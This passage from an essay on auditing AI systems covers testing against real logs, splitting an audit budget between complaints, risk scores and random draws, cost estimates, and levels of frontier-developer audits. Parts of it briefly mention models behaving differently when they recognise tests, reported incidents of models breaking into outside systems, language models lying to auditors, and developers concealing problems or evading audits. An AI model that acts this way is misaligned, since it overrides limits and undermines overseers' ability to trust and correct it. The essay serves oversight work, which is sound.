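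The city agency could use real conversations to check its own tests. Suppose the housing chatbot correctly handles 98 of 100 gas leak reports that inspectors invent, but the logs show that it correctly handled only 85 of 100 real ones. Chance is unlikely to explain such a gap. The inspectors could then give the tenants' real messages to the same version of the chatbot. If it again gets about 85 right, the invented reports were probably too easy or too obviously tests. If it gets 98 right, the system the inspectors are testing does not behave like the one the tenants used, and they should ask the provider why.

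Logs are less useful for rare dangers. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that occurs in one reply in 100,000, inspectors would need to check about 300,000 replies and recognise the fault when they saw it. They still need staged tests for such dangers and for those that no user has yet encountered, even though the model may recognise some of the tests.

Access to logs also raises privacy questions, since tenants may tell a chatbot about debts, illness or violence at home. The OpenAI researchers removed identifying information automatically, used only conversations from people who had allowed their data to improve models, and published only totals and statistical comparisons. They also excluded business accounts and other companies' products built on OpenAI's models. An inspector who copied those exclusions would miss many of the systems a city most needs to check, such as a hospital's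 hiring tool. The law would have to give inspectors access to business records without every user's consent, with strict limits on who can read them and for how long.

Inspectors also need to know which logs exist. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of security tests for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems, and found three. The search missed a set of relevant records, which the company discovered in August while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator. Those records contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search that followed, covering about 481 million records. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million of them, which one of the company's own models reviewed without finding any further incidents as serious. Because an operator that selects the relevant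 records may leave some out by mistake, an inspector should ask for a list of all the operator's logs and choose the sample from it.

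## Dividing one audit budget

An agency can use complaints, risk scores and random draws to choose which systems to audit, but each audit used for one method leaves one fewer for the others. Suppose 60 of the city's 1,000 AI systems have a serious fault, which users can see in 30 of them but not in the other 30. People have complained about 40 systems, of which 12 have a visible fault and the rest have none. A risk score flags 200 systems, of which 18 have a visible fault and 18 have a hidden one. The agency can do 100 audits, and we assume for now that each audit finds any fault present.

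An audit then has a 6 per cent chance of finding a fault in a randomly chosen system, an 18 per cent chance in a flagged one and a 30 per cent chance in one with complaints. The table shows the average result of five ways to use the budget.

| Use of the 100 audits | Faults found | Hidden faults found |
|---|---|---|
| All random | 6 | 3 |
| All from the flagged group | 18 | 9 |
| Complaints only (60 audits unspent) | 12 | 0 |
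| 40 complaints, 60 flagged | 22.8 | 5.4 |
| 40 complaints, 40 flagged, 20 random | 20.4 | 4.2 |

Dividing the audits between complaints and flagged systems finds the most faults. Using 20 of those audits on randomly chosen systems instead finds 2.4 fewer faults a year, and about half of those missed are hidden faults.

These figures ignore overlap between the groups, but it makes little difference here. At most, the score would have flagged all 40 systems that drew complaints. Once the agency had audited those, 24 faults would remain among the other 160 flagged systems, a rate of 15 per cent instead of 18. Audits split three ways would then find about 19 faults instead of 20.

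### How much a hidden fault counts

The best division depends on how much more the agency values finding a hidden fault than a visible one. Let a visible fault be worth 1 and a hidden one w. The average value of an audit is then

- 0.30 for a system that has drawn complaints
- 0.09 + 0.09w for a flagged system
- 0.03 + 0.03w for a randomly drawn system.

If w is 1, complaints are the best use of an audit. Flagged systems overtake them once w exceeds about 2.3.

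There are good reasons to set w higher than that. Without an audit, a visible fault might last another six months before complaints or bad publicity forced a repair, while a hidden one might last three years. If both do the same harm each month, w is 6. An audit of a flagged system is then worth 0.63, more than twice as much as one that follows a complaint, and the agency should use all 100 audits on flagged systems.

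An agency that ignored complaints would soon receive fewer of them, and some authorities have a legal duty to handle them. An agency can also make complaint audits more valuable by choosing which complaints to audit.

A random audit is worth a third as much as an audit of a flagged system, whatever the value of w, because the score in the example is equally good at detecting both kinds of fault. A score built from past complaints might be much worse at detecting hidden faults. If the 200 flagged systems contained 27 visible faults and only 3 hidden ones, a random audit would be worth more once w exceeded 7. The agency needs some random audits to learn which kind of score it has.

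### Why one year of random audits is not enough

About 16 of the 20 random audits will be of systems that the score has not flagged. The 800 unflagged systems contain 24 faults, a rate of 3 per cent, so there is a 61 per cent chance (0.97¹⁶) that all 16 will be clean. If they are, the agency can be 95 per cent confident only that the fault rate among unflagged systems is below about 17 per cent. That is almost the rate in the flagged group, so the agency could barely tell whether its score is useful.

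Over five years, the agency would audit about 80 unflagged systems. If it found two faults, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the fault rate would run from about 0.3 to 9 per cent. The agency could then be fairly sure that unflagged systems were safer than flagged ones, but it would not know by how much.

Pooling five years of audits is difficult because many of the systems will have changed in the meantime. Five similar cities could get as much information in one year if each made 20 random audits and shared the results. They would have to use the same test and definition of a serious fault.

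### Finding faults and measuring them with the same audits

The agency can also learn more from its targeted audits if it draws the 40 flagged systems at random from the 200, instead of picking the 40 with the highest scores. Those 40 audits then give an estimate for the flagged group, and all 20 random audits can go to unflagged systems. If the agency finds faults at the expected rates, its estimate for the whole city is

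0.2 × 18 per cent + 0.8 × 3 per cent = 6 per cent.

The margin of error is about 6 percentage points, compared with about 10 for an estimate from 20 random audits of the whole city. Dividing the budget this way finds 0.6 fewer faults a year, because unflagged systems have fewer faults.

Henderson and colleagues tested a more flexible version of this idea with the IRS, drawing tax returns at random within risk groups. The authority can always audit the returns with the highest predicted underpayments and draw only from the rest. One setting controls how strongly the draw favours risky groups. The authority can also guarantee each group a minimum chance of selection, which makes the estimate steadier but recovers a little less tax.

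An alternative is to set aside a tenth of audits for a random sample and base the estimate on that sample alone. In the simulations, this recovered $41.3 million over nine years, and its estimates were typically off by 37 per cent. With one choice of settings, drawing from risk groups recovered $40.5 million, and its estimates were typically off by about 25 per cent. The difference in revenue could be due to chance. The risk-group estimates were steadier because they used all the audits instead of a tenth of them.

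Henderson and colleagues also tried favouring returns the model was uncertain about, hoping to learn more from each audit. This recovered no more tax than choosing the highest predictions, and the resulting estimates were almost as biased. It also led to more audits of people with high incomes, for whom the model's errors were largest.

The city agency could not copy the full method yet. The tax model used 500 facts about each return. The simulated authority did only random audits for its first two years, 600 a year, because results took a year to arrive. In the city, 100 random audits over a year would find about six faults, far too few to train a model. The agency would get most of the benefit by sorting systems into two or three broad risk groups and drawing at random within each.

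### Running the mixture

Triage means sorting complaints by urgency before deciding what to do about each one. Suppose a phone call and a look at the documents let the agency pick out 15 of the 40 systems, and these 15 contain 10 of the 12 faults. Each of the other 25 has only an 8 per cent chance of a fault, so those 25 audits would do more good in the flagged group. With 15 audits for complaints, 65 for flagged systems and 20 at random, the agency would find about 23 faults, six of them hidden. That is as many as the best mixture in the table finds, and the agency would keep its random audits.

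The agency should weigh how much harm a fault would do as well as how likely it is. A report that the housing chatbot ignored a gas leak might have only a 25 per cent chance of revealing a real fault, while a report that it gave the wrong day for bin collection might have a 60 per cent chance. If the first fault would do 100 times as much harm, the agency should use its inspection on the gas leak report first. It can ask the chatbot's provider to reply in writing about the bins.

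Europe's data protection authorities show how complaints can crowd out other work. They must both handle complaints and investigate on their own initiative, according to FRA, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth's summary of the agency's findings says that most authorities reported lacking the resources for their duties, and that complaints take up a large proportion of their work. Some authorities group similar complaints or use standard replies, but the legal website Lawrope reports that the volume remains a challenge for them.

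Random audits are easy to cut when work piles up, because each one finds fewer faults than the alternatives. The agency should therefore fix their number before the year begins, have someone other than the inspectors draw the sample, and forbid substitutions. The IRS protected its random sample when a backlog during the pandemic led it to shrink its research audits for the 2020 tax year. GAO reports that the IRS kept the 1,500 returns drawn from the whole population and dropped the extra sample of high-risk returns.

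OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, also combines several ways of choosing workplaces to inspect. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, its main target list includes workplaces with high or rising injury rates, a random sample of workplaces that did not report injury data, and some with low rates. In the early 2000s, OSHA added 200 randomly chosen low-rate workplaces from dangerous industries, the trade magazine ISHN reports. Insurance Journal (2020) describes a change that lets inspectors check only a workplace's records if they find it was listed because of wrong data, which leaves more time for workplaces that belong on the list.

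The agency should also use the results of random audits to improve its risk score. Suppose five years of random audits find faults in eight of 80 unflagged systems, and six of those eight had recently switched to a new underlying model. The agency could then add recent model changes to its score. It should test the new score on the following year's random audits, because a pattern in only eight systems may be a coincidence. To find new or rarely seen errors more deliberately, the IRS groups tax returns by how much they might reveal about such errors, and then draws at random from each group. GAO warned that it could take years to know whether this redesigned sampling works, because audit results vary so much by chance.

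The agency must also reserve time to check that operators have corrected the faults it found. If repeating a failed test takes a fifth as long as a full audit, checking 20 repairs takes as long as four audits. If audits find faults in 18 per cent of flagged systems, a check is a better use of time than auditing another flagged system when more than 3.6 per cent of repairs (a fifth of 18 per cent) have failed. A full second audit would be worthwhile only if more than 18 per cent had failed. These thresholds ignore deterrence, which is a further reason to return to past violators.

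How soon inspectors should return depends on what they found last time and how quickly standards slip. *When Should the FDA Inspect Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Facilities* (2023) models this choice for the US drug regulator, which must balance the risk of an unexpected disruption at a factory against the value of keeping it open. It recommends concentrating inspections on high-risk factories that make critical drugs, and notes that the regulator needs to better understand how quality declines over time. An agency inspecting AI systems knows even less about this decline, so it should record how long each repair lasts.

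### What an audit costs

The example assumes that all audits cost the same and are perfectly accurate. Few prices for audits of ordinary AI systems are public, but the certification company BSI has published *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025), which lists its fees for checks that some high-risk systems will need under the EU AI Act. BSI was still seeking official approval to carry out those checks when it published the list.

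BSI charges €4,356 a day to assess a system's documents, data and models, with a minimum of three days, and €2,390 a day to assess the provider's quality management. Its application fee starts at €6,535 for new clients and is €3,265 for existing ones. For a new client, a three-day system assessment with two days on quality management would cost about €24,000, before an annual fee and any discount for small companies, so one hundred such audits would cost about €2.4 million. A public inspector may cost less per day, but inspecting a live system could take longer than reviewing documents the provider has prepared.

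Computing can cost much less than staff time. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI tool that checks individual tasks in benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Each check cost about $0.60 on average. If checking a chatbot conversation cost the same, the agency could have a model read 1,000 conversations for $600. If the model marked 50 as suspicious and an inspector spent 15 minutes on each, the review would take 12.5 hours and cost several thousand euros at BSI's daily rate.

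Experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest when to stop spending on access, data and computing, although they did not put prices on them. When their artificial auditors had to detect lies by language models, increasing the number of replies from 100 to 3,000 raised the score, on the scale from 0.5 to 1, by about 0.17 without access to the model's internal layers, but by only 0.06 with it. Making the auditor 25 times as large added at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 replies. For detecting swapped responses, using more than about 100 test queries per model helped little. Once further work on one system adds so little, an authority should spend the rest of its time on another.

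The amount of access auditors needed also varied between models. Using only the text of the replies, they scored 0.91 on one language model and 0.78 on another. A rule that gives inspectors the same access to every system could therefore give them more than they need for some systems and too little for others.

Cheaper, shallower audits can find more faults in total but fewer hidden ones. Suppose a light check costs a fifth of a full audit and finds 60 per cent of visible faults but only 10 per cent of hidden ones. For the price of 40 full audits, the agency could check all 200 flagged systems lightly. It would find 12.6 faults instead of 7.2, but only 1.8 hidden faults instead of 3.6. Full audits would be better if finding one hidden fault were worth more than finding four visible ones.

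Maintaining the risk score also costs money. Without the score, the agency would choose the 40 audits now spent on flagged systems at random and find 2.4 faults. The score lets the agency find that many in about 13 audits, so it is worth having if its yearly maintenance costs less than about 27 audits. The score is useful only if the agency has inspectors to act on it. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an IRS official said the IRS might not use one model for prioritising tax returns, because the programme might no longer have staff to do the audits.

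### Thousands of deployers or a few developers

An authority that oversees a few dozen model developers may be able to audit all of them. It then doesn't need a score to choose between companies, and 30 companies would be too few to train one. It still has to decide how deeply to examine each company. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance and gives rough costs, which it describes as highly uncertain.

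| Level | Duration | Access | Estimated cost | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The model's outputs and a few internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Several months or more | Some of the model's internals, logs, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
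| 3, high | Several years | All models, processes and relevant staff | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Also hardware checks and tamper-evident records | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The proposal recommends the first level for all leading developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026, it estimated that the third might become feasible in early 2027 and the fourth late that year, if investment began soon.

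The AI Office in Brussels wrote to more than 30 companies in August. Auditing 30 of them once, five at the second level and 25 at the first, would cost at least $12.5 million to $20 million at these prices. The same money would pay for several hundred audits of deployers at BSI's rates. But a fault in one developer's model can affect thousands of systems that other companies build on it, so the more expensive audits may still prevent more harm per dollar.

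Audits that cover every company may still check only part of what each one does. Second-level auditors would repeat a sample of the developer's own safety tests and interview staff from several departments, assuming that the areas they sample are typical of the rest. That assumption is much safer if the auditors draw the sample themselves from a complete list.

A developer's work has no obvious units for such a list. Bodkin and colleagues, who propose auditing whether staff understand AI-written research, define a unit by its purpose and effect. One unit might be an experiment and its conclusions, however many pieces of code it involved. Auditors could divide their time among these units much as the city divides its 100 audits, choosing some based on employee tips, some based on warning signs, and some at random.

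Timing would also differ within a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests examining slow-changing matters, such as management and safety culture, once or twice a year. New models and serious incidents would trigger their own reviews, and software would monitor the model's everyday behaviour continuously. Auditors would state the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model version, and the finding would lapse when those conditions no longer held.

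An authority with thousands of deployers can gain some of the same advantages if it groups systems by supplier. If the city's 1,000 systems came from 150 suppliers, the agency could audit 50 suppliers a year and reach all of them in three years. It could use the other 50 audits on customers such as the hospital, to check whether its recruiters ever open the applications that the tool scores poorly.
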